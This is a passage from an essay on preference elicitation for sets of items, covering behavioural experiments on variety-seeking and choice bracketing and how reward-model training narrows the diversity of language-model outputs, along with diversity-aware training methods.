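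Open questions led to better predictions than written descriptions for the articles and e-mail addresses, and about equally good ones for the moral judgments. Participants generally found answering questions less demanding than writing a description, especially when they only had to say yes or no or judge an example, but these easiest questions did not give the best predictions.

The test scored each article, situation or address separately. A user who says she likes science but not finance has told the model a lot about how she would rate the sixteen articles, but not whether she would like to read sixteen science articles in a row. An open question could have revealed this preference, but the answer would not have improved the score.

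It may also matter when a program asks each kind of question. In *When and How to Ask*, Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026) showed 328 people eight scripted conversations and had them pick the reply they would prefer from a recommender. While the user's wishes were still vague, most preferred a question about attributes, such as "What kind of movies do you like?" As the wishes became more specific, more people preferred to choose between particular items. Only 21 percent thought attribute questions worked in every situation, and only 25 percent thought item questions did.

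The survey measured which questions people like but didn't test which lead to better recommendations, and it concerned single items. A similar order seems sensible for sets. A program could first ask Maya what the evening is for, then show her two complete playlists once it can make two that are both close to what she wants.

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that recommends investment portfolios and combines several kinds of question in one conversation. The program can ask the user to compare two portfolios, say which of two goals matters more, confirm a rule or explain something in her own words. Before each turn, it calculates how every possible answer to a question would change its estimates, and it favors the question expected to most reduce uncertainty about the ranking.

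A portfolio is a set of investments, but GUIDE treats it as a single item with features such as volatility and fees. Brafman and colleagues had used the same idea for sets in general. This approach can represent a preference for balance, for example with a feature that is highest when the portfolio is half stocks and half bonds. In the test, the program chose from 75 finished portfolios, so it did not need to determine whether two particular investments belonged together.

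The users in this test were also simulated. GUIDE's *regret*, the difference in value between the best portfolio and the one it recommended, averaged 0.278 after one question and 0.038 after five. Two earlier methods started at 0.678 and 0.651. A version of GUIDE that could only ask for comparisons started at 0.279, so the variety of questions can't explain GUIDE's low initial regret. That version kept GUIDE's two other advantages, its assumptions based on a survey of real investors and its search for the features that mattered to the user.

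Using several kinds of question sometimes helped during the first five turns. After that, for two of the five simulated investors, the full program's recommendations became less steady, while the version that asked only for comparisons kept improving and ended up better. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that a question of a rarely used type can look informative but disturb estimates that were already good.

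### When to stop asking

Every question uses up some of the person's patience. Park, Donahue and Raghavan, in *When to Ask a Question*, set out a simple model of this cost. The user wants an output with *n* yes-or-no features, such as which sights to include in a trip. The program asks about *k* of them and guesses the rest. If *B* of its guesses are wrong, the user's benefit is

U = n − k − B

so a question costs her as much as a wrong guess. If the program always guesses the more likely option, it is wrong at most half the time. Asking about a feature therefore saves at most half a wrong guess on that feature, which is less than the question costs. A question is worthwhile only if the answer also improves the guesses about other features.

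In the model, one answer can indicate a user's other preferences because there are two types of user with opposite tastes. Each user departs from her type on each feature with probability *p*. The benefit is the number of features the program gets right minus the number of questions it asks. Suppose there are ten features, *p* is 0.1 and the two types are equally common. With no questions, the program gets five features wrong on average, for a benefit of 5. One question usually reveals the user's type. The program then gets about 1.6 of the other nine features wrong, and the benefit rises to 7.4. A second question reduces the benefit to 6.6.

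If 90 percent of users belong to one type, asking nothing and treating everyone as that type gives the highest average benefit, 8.2, compared with 7.4 after one question. But nine out of ten features are then wrong for users of the rarer type, and their benefit is only 1. Park and colleagues find that a program designed to reduce such inequality should ask more questions, even though most users don't need them.

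The model has no set-level preferences, because each feature is right or wrong by itself, but its main lesson still applies to them. Asking about a single museum may settle only whether to include it, while asking "How many museums would be too many?" can affect every other choice in the trip.

A program can also be uncertain about something that makes no difference. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, propose a rule for deciding what to do:

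- **Act** if some choice is acceptable whatever the missing answer turns out to be.
- **Ask** if every possible answer would leave an acceptable choice, but no choice suits all of them.
- **Relax** if no choice meets the stated limits, by proposing the smallest permitted change to them.

By this rule, the program doesn't need to know whether the user is Nora or Theo before it recommends a list of three songs, because the same list is best for both. It should ask if the user might be Dana.

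On 4,320 tasks involving object allocation, meeting schedules, apartments and matching, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response 92.6 percent of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should simply have acted. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 made 551 errors, 468 of them on tasks of this kind. Both models were much better at noticing when something was missing than at recognizing that it didn't matter.

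The wording of the instructions explains part of this. A further test used pairs of tasks in which only one task called for a question or a change of limits. Astra got both tasks right in 76.7 percent of pairs under the original instructions, and in 98.3 percent when the instructions spelled out what a response had to contain. Each task also had only one source of difficulty and stated everything else exactly, whereas a person planning a holiday will rarely be so clear.

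### Letting a solver find the set

A *solver* is a program that searches for the best set under stated limits. Most people can't write their wishes in the form it needs, but a language model can do that for them during a conversation. In *LAPPI*, Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025) built such a system and tested it on day trips. The user describes what she enjoys, GPT-4 suggests places, and she picks the ones that interest her. The model then scores each place from 0 to 10 and estimates how long a visit takes. Google Maps supplies the travel times, and the user sets a limit for the whole trip. The solver looks for the route within that limit that has the highest total score after a small deduction for time.

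Twelve people each planned trips to three cities they had never visited. They used two versions of LAPPI and, for comparison, a combination of Google Maps, web search and ChatGPT. They rated both versions of LAPPI as more efficient and easier to use than the ordinary tools, though not significantly more enjoyable. The study is small, but its participants were real people choosing whole sets.

The conversation can bring out set-level preferences that the solver cannot use, because the score of a trip is the sum of the scores of its places. Places affect one another only through the route, as when two neighboring museums need less walking. If a user loves museums but wants no more than two, GPT-4 could lower the scores of museums, but this would lower the first museum's score as much as the fifth's. The general framework could handle this wish by counting each museum as 1 toward a total with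 a limit of 2, but the only limit the trip planner takes from the user is on time.

When a user picks more places than she has time for, the solver leaves some out, and the map shows them as pins without numbers. She can then change her wishes and run it again. In this design, she has to notice what is missing and decide what to give up.

A program could instead treat the conflict as a reason to ask. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* gives the example of a group looking for an apartment when none meets both their budget and their commuting limit. More questions about taste can't help them, so the program should propose changing one of the limits. A trip planner might tell its user, "These seven places take nine hours and you have eight. Would you rather skip the castle or start an hour earlier?" She would compare two complete plans, and her answer would show how much the castle is worth to her as part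 of this trip.

Astra correctly identified all 720 tasks in which the limits had to change. None of its proposals passed the full check, because each left out a required field. The original instructions had not consistently asked for that field, so the failures are weak evidence of how good the proposals were. In a separate test with clearer instructions, Astra completed 99.1 percent of 540 tasks after receiving a response to its question or proposal, so it could nearly always use the response in problems as well defined as these.

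### Two questions after a dislike

Suppose Dana presses "dislike" on A3 after hearing A1 and A2. To find out whether Dana dislikes the song or the repetition, the program asks, "Should I drop that song for good, or just from this list?" Dana answers, "Just this list. It's a good song, but I've already had two of theirs."

The program keeps A3 for other occasions and records that repeats bother her. Her answer doesn't show whether she minds the second song by an artist or only the third, since someone happy with two would have answered the same way. So the program asks, "Would you like one song by them this time, or two?" Dana says, "One is enough." The program offers her A1, B and C and stops asking questions, because nothing more she could say about repeats would change the list.

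If Dana had answered, "For good, I can't stand the chorus," the program should have lowered its score for A3 and left its estimate of λ alone. She might still want both A1 and A2, so the program would next ask whether she prefers the set A1, A2 and B or the set A1, B and C.

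## Whether people want the sets they ask for

When Dana said that one song by an artist was enough, the program stopped asking. If it had offered her songs one at a time, she might have accepted a second by that artist. In experiments since 1990, people who chose several things at once picked more variety than people who chose them one by one, and they often wanted less variety when the time came to use them.

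### Three snacks, chosen together or one by one

Itamar Simonson described the best-known experiment in his 1990 paper, *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior*. People chose three snacks to eat on three different days, either all in advance or one on each day. *Diversification Bias* (Read and Loewenstein, 1995) reports that 64 percent of those who chose in advance picked three different snacks, compared with 9 percent of those who chose each day.

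Read and Loewenstein repeated the experiment with 378 students, who chose among six snacks, such as Snickers bars and tortilla chips, in three weekly classes. They added several conditions to find out what caused the difference.

| How the students chose | Picked three different snacks | Average number of kinds |
|---|---|---|
| One each week, not knowing there would be more | 8% | 1.61 |
| One each week, knowing about all three and seeing their earlier choices | 16% | 1.66 |
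| One each week, after predicting their later choices in week one | 31% | 1.94 |
| All three in week one | 45% | 2.27 |
| All three in week one, after tasting every snack | 46% | 2.29 |

The second row shows a test of whether the students who chose weekly wanted variety but lost track of what they had already eaten. Reminding them made no reliable difference. The students in the third row predicted less variety than the advance choosers picked, and then largely followed their predictions, although no one reminded them. Read and Loewenstein suggest that the predictions served as a plan. If so, asking someone what she will want on Thursday can affect what she takes that day.

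A smaller experiment cut the wait between choices to less than a minute. On Halloween in 1993, children at two neighboring houses could choose between Three Musketeers and Milky Way bars. All 13 children who chose two bars at one house took one of each. Of the 25 who chose one bar at each house, 12 ended up with one of each, about as many as coin tosses would produce. The sample was small, but chance is very unlikely to explain a difference this large. Fullness is also very unlikely to explain it, because no child had time to eat the first bar before choosing the second.

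Shopping records show a similar pattern. *The Influence of Purchase Quantity and Display Format on Consumer Preference* (Simonson and Winer, 1992) found that households buying more yogurt at once were more likely to include flavors they didn't usually buy. But a family might buy more yogurt and different flavors because it has guests, so the records are weaker evidence than the experiments.

### Choice bracketing

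Read, Loewenstein and Rabin (1999) named this kind of effect in *Choice Bracketing*. A person *brackets broadly* if she considers the consequences of several choices together, and *narrowly* if she makes each choice in isolation. The children at one house treated two bars as a pair, and most of the others seem to have treated each house as a separate choice.

If Dana bracketed narrowly, picking each song only by how much she likes it, she would end up with three by the same artist, the worst list for her. Read and colleagues conclude that broad bracketing generally leads to better choices, that people often fail to bracket broadly even when they could, and that narrow bracketing is sometimes better.

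The size of the bracket also affects what people ask for. Read and Loewenstein describe a study in which people imagined a week-long conference and ordered rich bread puddings in advance. People who filled in one form for the whole week ordered 2.3 on average, while those whose form separated the weekdays from the weekend ordered 4. They seem to have allowed themselves a certain number per period, regardless of its length. A traveler who says "no more than two museums" may likewise mean per day, per city or for the whole trip, and a program that plans a three-city trip one city at a time could end up with six.

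A program also can't assume that someone answering questions one at a time has the rest of the set in mind. *Revealing choice bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2024) tested this with investments, divisions of money between people, and a shopping task in which the researchers set the value of the goods. Between 40 and 43 percent of participants made choices consistent with narrow bracketing (making each choice in isolation), and between 0 and 16 percent with broad bracketing (considering all the choices together). Many participants fit neither description exactly.

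### A mistake about boredom, or insurance

Read and Loewenstein called the extra variety a *diversification bias* because they thought people were making a mistake about their own future tastes. A simplified version of their model shows the mistake they had in mind. Suppose a set of snacks is worth

a × (number of favorites)ʳ + b × (number of second choices)ʳ

where a and b are the values of one snack of each kind, and r is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how little the person tires of a repeat. At r = 1, she doesn't tire at all. If a is 1 and b is 0.8, one snack of each kind is always worth 1.8. Two favorites are worth 1.41 at r = 0.5 and 1.93 at r = 0.95, so she should take two favorites once r is above about 0.85. The value of r should rise with the time between snacks, because an orange today has little effect on how an orange tastes next week. Someone who imagines the week as shorter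 than it is will use too low an r and pick too much variety.

Several results support this explanation. Among students who chose in advance and took two snacks of one kind and one of another, 65 percent put the odd one in the middle, as if to recover from the first. Among those who chose the same mix week by week, 28 percent ate the odd one in the middle, where a random order would put it a third of the time. In an older study that Read and Loewenstein cite, people ate yogurt while listening to the same piece of music every day for a week. They expected to like both much less by the end, but they came to like the yogurt more, and their liking for the music fell less than they had predicted.

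Drawing attention to the gap in time may also help. Read and Loewenstein asked 122 graduate students to imagine choosing three snacks for three consecutive weeks. Those who answered this question first picked 2.17 kinds on average, while those who had just answered the same question about three consecutive days picked 1.90. With real snacks and 61 students, the averages were 2.29 and 2.00, a difference that could be due to chance.

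The most direct evidence comes from the second and third classes, when the researchers asked the students who had chosen in advance whether they would now prefer a different snack. Of the 84 who gave complete answers, 37 changed their minds at least once, and 31 of those 37 wanted less variety than they had planned. The other 47 stood by every choice. The average number of kinds of snack fell only from 2.09 to 1.8, still above the 1.61 for students who chose week by week. The students knew they would receive the original snack whatever they said, which may have made them less willing to admit a change of mind.

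The main reply is that variety can be sensible insurance. Someone who isn't sure she will like a snack can choose three different ones to avoid getting three bad ones. Someone who chooses weekly doesn't need this protection because she can switch after a bad first week. Read and Loewenstein tested this idea by letting some students taste everything before choosing, which made no difference (last row of the table). But most students probably already knew what a Snickers bar tasted like, and they couldn't learn from a sample what they would feel like eating in two weeks.

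Uncertainty about future moods is a better reason for variety when people can choose from the set later than when they must assign each item to a date in advance. A shopper who buys three kinds of soup can open whichever she wants that day. The students had to assign each snack to a date, so as a guess about their mood in week three, chips made sense only if they were the snack most likely to appeal then. A freezer full of dinners leaves the choice open, as the soup does, while a week of fixed restaurant bookings settles it in advance. A program that treats the two cases alike will misinterpret the wish for variety in one of them.

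People's tendency to overestimate how quickly they will tire of something can't explain everything, either. In the first experiment in *Which Is Better* (2001), people made two choices between audio tracks, which they heard back to back. They liked the sets with little variety most, yet were more likely to choose varied sets when they made both choices at once. They had no waiting time between tracks to misjudge, so the cause may have been the bracketing itself, because people who pick a pair seem to think it should be mixed. But the experiment used sets of two tracks, not thirty, and doesn't show that Maya would have enjoyed eleven songs by one singer.

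Variety also has some value to the people who get it. Brown and Feinberg (2004), in *A Variety of Effects*, reanalyzed earlier data on how much people enjoyed varied sequences and found that variety added more to enjoyment than the first analysis had suggested.

### When a bigger set looks worse

In the snack experiments, people chose the members of one set together or separately. Other research has compared how people judge rival sets when they see them together or separately. In *separate evaluation* a person judges one option without seeing the other, and in *joint evaluation* she sees them side by side.

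In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) asked 104 students to imagine a clearance sale of dinnerware. One set had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24, plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. Some students saw only one set and said what they would pay for it, while others priced both.

| | 24 good pieces | 31 good pieces and 9 broken |
|---|---|---|
| Judged alone | $32.69 | $23.25 |
| Judged side by side | $29.70 | $32.03 |

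A shopper who sees only the larger set can't easily tell whether 31 good pieces is a lot for the price, but she knows that broken saucers are bad. When she sees both sets, the seven extra pieces are obvious. Hsee's *evaluability hypothesis* is that when people judge something alone, the features that are easy to judge without a comparison influence them most, even if other features matter more. In another of his studies, students who saw only one serving of ice cream offered more for seven ounces overflowing a small cup ($2.26) than for eight ounces in a large cup that wasn't full ($1.66). Students who saw both offered more for the eight ounces.

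These purchases were imaginary, but John List found the same reversal in 2002 among people bidding their own money at a sports card show. *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Non-Market Valuation?* (Alevy, List and Adamowicz, 2010) describes and extends his study. Both studies used a bundle of ten baseball cards and another with the same ten plus three in poor condition. In the later study, where bidders could not see the cards' professional grades, the book values were about $15 and $18. Ordinary visitors who saw only one bundle bid more on average for the ten cards, while those who saw both bid more for the thirteen. The effect was weaker among dealers in both studies, as one would expect if experience provides the comparison that other people lack.

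Seeing rival sets side by side may not always help people choose. It seems right for dinnerware, because the owner can throw the broken pieces away and keep the rest, so the larger set can't reasonably be worth less. But bad songs on a playlist will still play. If Maya values a list of 24 good songs above the same list with seven more good songs and nine that she hates, she may be right, and seeing both lists might only tempt her to pick the longer one.

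Hsee thinks side-by-side judgments better reflect the objective quality of the options, but separate judgments often better predict how much people will enjoy what they get, because people usually experience only one option. He imagines a novelist who shows a critic two versions of a book. The critic compares them, but readers will see only one, and they might have liked the version the critic rejected better. Hsee and Zhang (2004) make a similar point about jobs. Someone may choose a tedious job that pays $70,000 over an interesting one that pays $60,000, even if the interesting job would make her happier.

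Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, asks whether either method is reliable. People who judge an option alone may overlook something important because they can't assess it, while people who compare options may give too much weight to a difference that will hardly affect them afterwards. Song count and the number of sights on an itinerary are plausible examples of such differences.

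### Standards that change while people look

Asking people for their standards before they have seen any examples may not work well, because they work out some of their standards while judging them. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners grade a language model's outputs, using a tool that helped them turn their criteria into automatic checks. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them decide on the criteria. They added criteria when they noticed new kinds of mistakes and reinterpreted some they already had. The researchers call this *criteria drift*.

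The study was small and qualitative, and the practitioners graded outputs one by one, so it doesn't measure how standards for whole sets change. A user may not mind two similar shop names, but after reading six she may decide that the list needs more variety. A program that still treats her approval of the second name as a fixed fact about her taste will then be wrong.

How people view the options may influence which standards they form. *Choosing among options presented sequentially versus simultaneously* (Basu and Savani, 2018), a review of studies on choosing one option from several, reports that people who see the options together tend to focus on how they differ, while people who see them one at a time consider each more as a whole. If that also holds for sets, people shown two playlists side by side would comment on the differences and might not mention a flaw that both share, such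 as a gloomy mood.

### What a program can do about it

Suppose Maya asks an assistant on Sunday to plan her lunches for five working days. She picks soup, curry, salad, noodles and a sandwich. On Tuesday the assistant asks whether she still wants the curry, and she says she would rather have soup again.

Showing Maya complete menus on Sunday, instead of asking her to assemble one, might have changed her answer. *The Offer Framing Effect* found in four experiments that people seek more variety when they choose items individually, such as two candy bars, than when they choose among ready-made bundles. So the variety in someone's list can depend on whether she built it item by item or picked it from finished lists, and not only on her taste. The experiments don't establish which list she would enjoy more.

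The assistant could also remind her on Sunday that a day will pass between lunches. The evidence for such reminders comes from the two snack experiments, whose results were clear for imagined choices but uncertain for real snacks.

The study in which students reconsidered their snacks is a closer precedent for asking both ways, once for the whole week and again on the day. It shows that the second answer can differ from the first in a predictable direction, but not that a program using both answers would serve people better than one using either. For Maya, it probably makes sense to decide on Sunday only what she has to buy then. She can choose each remaining lunch on the day she eats it, when the assistant can show her what she has already eaten that week so that she doesn't choose in isolation.

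The assistant might check again on Friday by asking Maya how the week's lunches were. Researchers have compared people's choices with their later ratings, as in the audio experiment, but memory can also mislead. Brown and Feinberg discuss earlier evidence that people remember varied sequences more favorably than they experienced them. Asking Maya to rate each lunch and then the whole week would show whether this had happened to her, though the daily ratings could miss a benefit that comes only from the week as a whole.

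The assistant should store the form of each question with its answer. "Five different lunches, chosen together on Sunday" and "soup again, chosen on Tuesday" are compatible, but they seem contradictory if stored only as "likes variety" and "likes repetition." Read and Loewenstein point out that, in theory, a person whose preferences depend on the bracket could pay to swap a candy bar for an orange when she considers it alone, then pay to swap back when she considers the pair. They think memory and attachment to what one already owns protect people from this in practice. A program that overwrites each answer with the next lacks these protections and could keep rearranging Maya's week. This recommendation is inferred from the experiments, none of which tested a program that keeps such records.

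When the assistant decides what to offer on Wednesday, Maya's reason for wanting variety matters more than which of her two answers came last. If she chose five different lunches because she expected to get bored, her choice on Tuesday is evidence that she was wrong. If she chose them because she wants to eat a mix of foods, a craving for soup doesn't cancel that aim. Read and Loewenstein suggest that planning many meals at once could help people keep to a varied diet, but they call this an open question because what people want on the day may differ greatly from what they planned. So the assistant could ask, "Did you want different lunches so you wouldn't get bored, or to eat a mix of things?" If she says boredom, it can offer soup again on Wednesday. If she says she wants a mix, it can give her soup today and keep the salad for tomorrow.

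## Batches of answers from a language model

Maya's assistant could ask her why she wanted five different lunches. But a company that trains a language model for millions of people largely determines how varied the model's answers will be before any user makes a request, often without meaning to.

A language model can produce a batch of answers in one reply or across replies to many users. A shop owner who asks for ten names gets them all in one reply. If a thousand shop owners each ask for one name, the thousand replies also form a batch, but each owner sees only one of them.

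To improve a model's answers, companies typically have people rate or compare answers to many requests. A program called a *reward model* learns to predict these judgments and scores new answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A rater can mark down a list of ten puns for monotony, so the scores may reflect variety within a single answer. But raters don't judge variety across answers, since even a rater who compares two only picks the better one. As with Dana's song ratings, the data therefore fit any preference about the set equally well.

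### How a small gap in scores decides the variety

To keep the model from drifting too far from where it started, training usually maximizes

average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

where the divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved and β (beta) sets how much that counts. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, give the optimum as

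π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β)

Here π(y) is the trained model's probability of giving answer y, π_ref(y) is the starting model's, r(y) is the reward, and ∝ means "in proportion to". The reward term scores each answer alone, while the penalty measures only how closely the whole spread of answers resembles the starting model's.

Suppose the reward model scores one shop name 1.0 and another 0.9, and the starting model was equally likely to suggest either. After training, the first is exp(0.1 ÷ β) times as likely as the second. A name is missing from four separate draws only when all four give the other name, so the average number of distinct names is 2 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴, where p is the probability of drawing the first name.

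| | First name | Second name | Distinct names in four draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50% | 50% | 1.88 |
| β = 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 1.71 |
| β = 0.02 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 1.03 |

Both names scored well. The difference of a tenth of a point between their scores determined how often each appears, although nobody rated a batch of four.

A higher β would make the second name come up more often, but it would do the same for bad names. If we add a third name with a reward of 0.3 and the same starting probability, it comes up less than 0.1 percent of the time at β = 0.1. At β = 1, the two good names are nearly level, at 42 and 38 percent, but the bad one comes up 21 percent of the time.

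*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with such a penalty, every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability, and presents this as protection against collapse. The protection is weak in the two-name example, where the second name appears in fewer than 3 percent of batches of four at β = 0.02.

If the two scores were equal, the formula would preserve the even split at any β. Real training may still lose it, because a more common answer gets reinforced more often, which makes it more common still. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the loss of variety to the goal of maximizing average reward, and argues that the penalty only opposes it. The paper proposes dividing an answer's reward by its probability, so that answers appear in proportion to their rewards. The first two names would then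 appear 53 and 47 percent of the time, which gives 1.87 distinct names on average in four draws. But if the bad name were included, it would appear 14 percent of the time, so this remedy also lowers quality unless bad answers score close to zero.

### Where the gap can come from

A gap of 0.1 may not mean that one name is better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favor text that sounds familiar, which they call *typicality bias*. They model the reward as the answer's true usefulness plus α (alpha) times the logarithm of its probability under the starting model. Among equally useful answers, training then raises each starting probability to the power

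γ = 1 + α ÷ β

and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives two equally useful names 60 and 40 percent. If α equals β, γ is 2 and the split becomes 69 to 31. If α is five times β, γ is 6 and the split is 92 to 8.

To check whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated answers. The answers in each pair responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating. The answer to which a base model (one not trained to follow instructions) assigned a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

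This is stronger evidence for the direction of the bias than for its cause. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be easier to predict, so raters may have preferred the more predictable answers because they were clearer. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because they come from the average log-probability per word fragment, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

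The reward model can add errors. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 ratings per answer for 15 answers to each of 50 open-ended requests, then compared the average ratings with scores from six leading reward models. The scores matched the ratings less closely among answers that people rated about equally. Some decline is unavoidable, since any imperfect score detects large differences more easily than small ones. But at a low β, small differences in score determine which of several good answers users see.

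### How alike the answers are

The main study by Jiang and colleagues covered 25 language models. Each model answered 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, with settings that allow a lot of randomness. A program turned every answer into a list of numbers and scored the similarity of each pair, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 percent of cases, the 50 answers from one model to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote identical sentences when asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth.

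*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures lack a fair comparison. The original study compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will score higher than that even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but less than the first comparison suggested.

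They also labeled what each answer to "Write a metaphor about time" compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of 750 answers from 15 newer models. The original study's data included 2,150 answers from 43 models to a nearly identical request, and a river appeared in 90.2 percent of them. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a human crowd might repeat itself too, but neither study measured this. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants, but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the replies.

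Neither comparison shows that rating single answers caused the sameness. Zhang and colleagues got better evidence by following one model, Tulu 3, through its training. Its developers had published a version from each stage, and Zhang and colleagues measured how much each version's poems differed from one another.

| Stage | Diversity of poems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% |
| After imitating example answers | 20.8% |
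| After learning from preferences between answers | 10.8% |

Preference training halved the variety that remained, but the larger drop came earlier, when the model was learning to copy examples without anyone's ratings. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which preference training also reduced variety, but the earlier imitation stage preserved it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, isolate the effect of scores most cleanly. They trained a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, further with a reward model that scored each answer alone. The average number of distinct answers per request in their test fell from 5.28 to 2.08, while the model's score in a standard comparison of answer quality, the only thing the training rewarded, rose from 31.9 to 48.7 percent.

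A single user may never notice the loss. The study of character names reports that models use some names more often than others, such as Elara in the case of Google's Gemma. Zhang and colleagues print three stories that a model wrote from the opening "Without a goodbye". All three begin with Elara vanishing and leaving her side of the bed cold. A reader who gets one of them has no reason to complain, but an editor who receives all three does. Her complaint is like Maya's about the eleven songs by one singer, except that the repetition here is spread across different people's requests.

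### Scoring answers as a group

Several training methods compare each answer with others to the same request. Diverse Preference Optimization, the method of Lanchantin and colleagues, changes which examples the model learns from:

1. The model writes a pool of answers, and a reward model scores each one.
2. A threshold picks out a group of good answers and a group of poor ones.
3. The method takes the most unusual good answer and the most ordinary poor one.
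4. Training makes the first more likely and the second less likely.

Standard preference training takes the highest and lowest scores instead. In one test, the model had to invent a person's first name, city of birth and occupation. The untrained version chose the name Astrid more than a tenth of the time. The new method increased the variety of these details by up to 45.6 percent over standard preference training, with no loss in measured quality.

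DARLING, the method of Li and colleagues, rewards a language model for variety as well as quality. The model writes eight answers to a request, and a second program groups them by meaning. Each answer's reward is its quality multiplied by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. A good answer therefore gets a lower reward if it repeats others, and a poor answer gets little even if it is unusual.

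Some methods from 2026 go further and reward whole sets. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, form many small sets from the answers to one problem and give each set the score

average reward × (number of different strategies ÷ number of answers)

An answer's credit is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all sets. This credit is close to marginal value, since it depends on the other answers in those sets.

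The table compares how these methods give credit to four shop names. Three are good, with a reward of 1, and one is bad, with a reward of 0. The puns count as one kind of name, and each of the other names is its own kind. Each figure is the name's credit minus the column average, before any rescaling. Poly-EPO uses sets of two.

| Name | Quality alone | DARLING | Poly-EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pun | +0.25 | +0.08 | 0 |
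| Second pun | +0.25 | +0.08 | 0 |
| Name of the street | +0.25 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
| Name that makes no sense | −0.75 | −0.58 | −0.17 |

Scoring the names only for quality encourages all three good names equally. Both other methods favor the street name because it adds something the puns don't.

They differ more over the name that makes no sense, which would get exactly as much credit as each pun if Poly-EPO used sets of three. Orney and colleagues work on mathematics, where a promising strategy may fail several times before it works, so they want original attempts to be able to earn credit even when they fail. A shop owner has less use for names that are original but bad, so a method that suits a search for proofs may not suit a list of names.

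On mathematics tests, Poly-EPO raised pass@k, the rate at which at least one of k attempts is right, by up to 20 percent. Models trained on correctness alone and models that got a separate bonus for each unusual answer both did worse than the untrained model once they had 32 attempts. Pass@k requires only one attempt to be right, so the result is weak evidence about a batch that someone will use in full.

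*SPIRAL* (2026) passes credit from sets to single answers in much the same way, but without a separate measure of diversity. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) has the model answer each request in six roles. An answer gets credit for its distance from the nearest of the other five, but only if it meets a quality threshold.

The reported losses in quality are small. After training with DARLING, the model gave 5.49 distinct answers, slightly more than before, and its quality score was 55.2 percent, compared with 48.7 percent after training on quality alone. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) found that giving diversity more weight steadily increased variety and barely affected role-playing quality.

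There are two reasons to be careful with these results. Language models judged the quality of DARLING's answers, and DARLING's training partly prepared it for the test of its diversity. The program that rewarded it for diversity came from the same earlier project as the test and learned from that project's human labels.

One example from Li and colleagues also shows a drawback that the scores did not reflect. A user asks for just one shop to try first for a leather wallet, without the reasoning. Before training, a larger Llama model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, but every answer included a long explanation, which the user had asked it to leave out.

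### When a user wants one answer

The wallet buyer might also object to the variety itself. She asked for one shop, and if Amazon is the best choice, a model that sometimes names another is giving her worse advice. The same goes for anyone who asks for the capital of Australia or the dose of a medicine. Training should produce a narrow spread of answers to such requests.

It is hard to say how often users want several answers to one request. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort real chatbot requests and ended up with 26,070 that allowed many good answers and 8,817 that did not. They had kept only short English requests from one-turn conversations, so these proportions may not hold for other uses. Also, a user whose request allows many answers may want only one.

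Training can allow for the difference if the reward depends on the request. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains a model to list several answers at once and rewards it for the number that are correct. When only one answer is correct and the model may give only one, this is the same as ordinary scoring for correctness, so nothing is lost on factual questions. A doctor's list of possible diagnoses would score higher if it covered more of the real possibilities. But this method requires a list of correct answers, which nobody can draw up for shop names.

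In open-ended writing, the request can rule out some kinds of variety and leave others open. *RISE-RL* (2026) uses a judge to compare sets of six pieces of creative writing, and instructs it not to count similarities required by the request as a lack of diversity. If a user wants a story about a lighthouse keeper who finds a letter, all six stories should contain the keeper and the letter, and the judge looks for differences in voice, structure and imagery. Answers can also vary too much, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) aims to correct both too much and too little variation.

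Even for the wallet, there is a case for recommending different shops to different users. If several shops are equally good, sending every buyer to the same one gives that shop all the business, an effect that no buyer's rating reflects. If one shop is better, variety makes some buyers worse off for the sake of the whole. A reward model's small preference for Amazon isn't enough to tell which situation is the real one.

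### Who decides what counts as different

Each of these methods needs a measure of variety, and the people who train the model choose it.

| Source | What counts as variety |
|---|---|
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Rare words, improbable answers, or a language model's opinion |
| Li and colleagues | Answers that a program classifies as different in meaning |
| Orney and colleagues | Different reasoning strategies, according to a language model |
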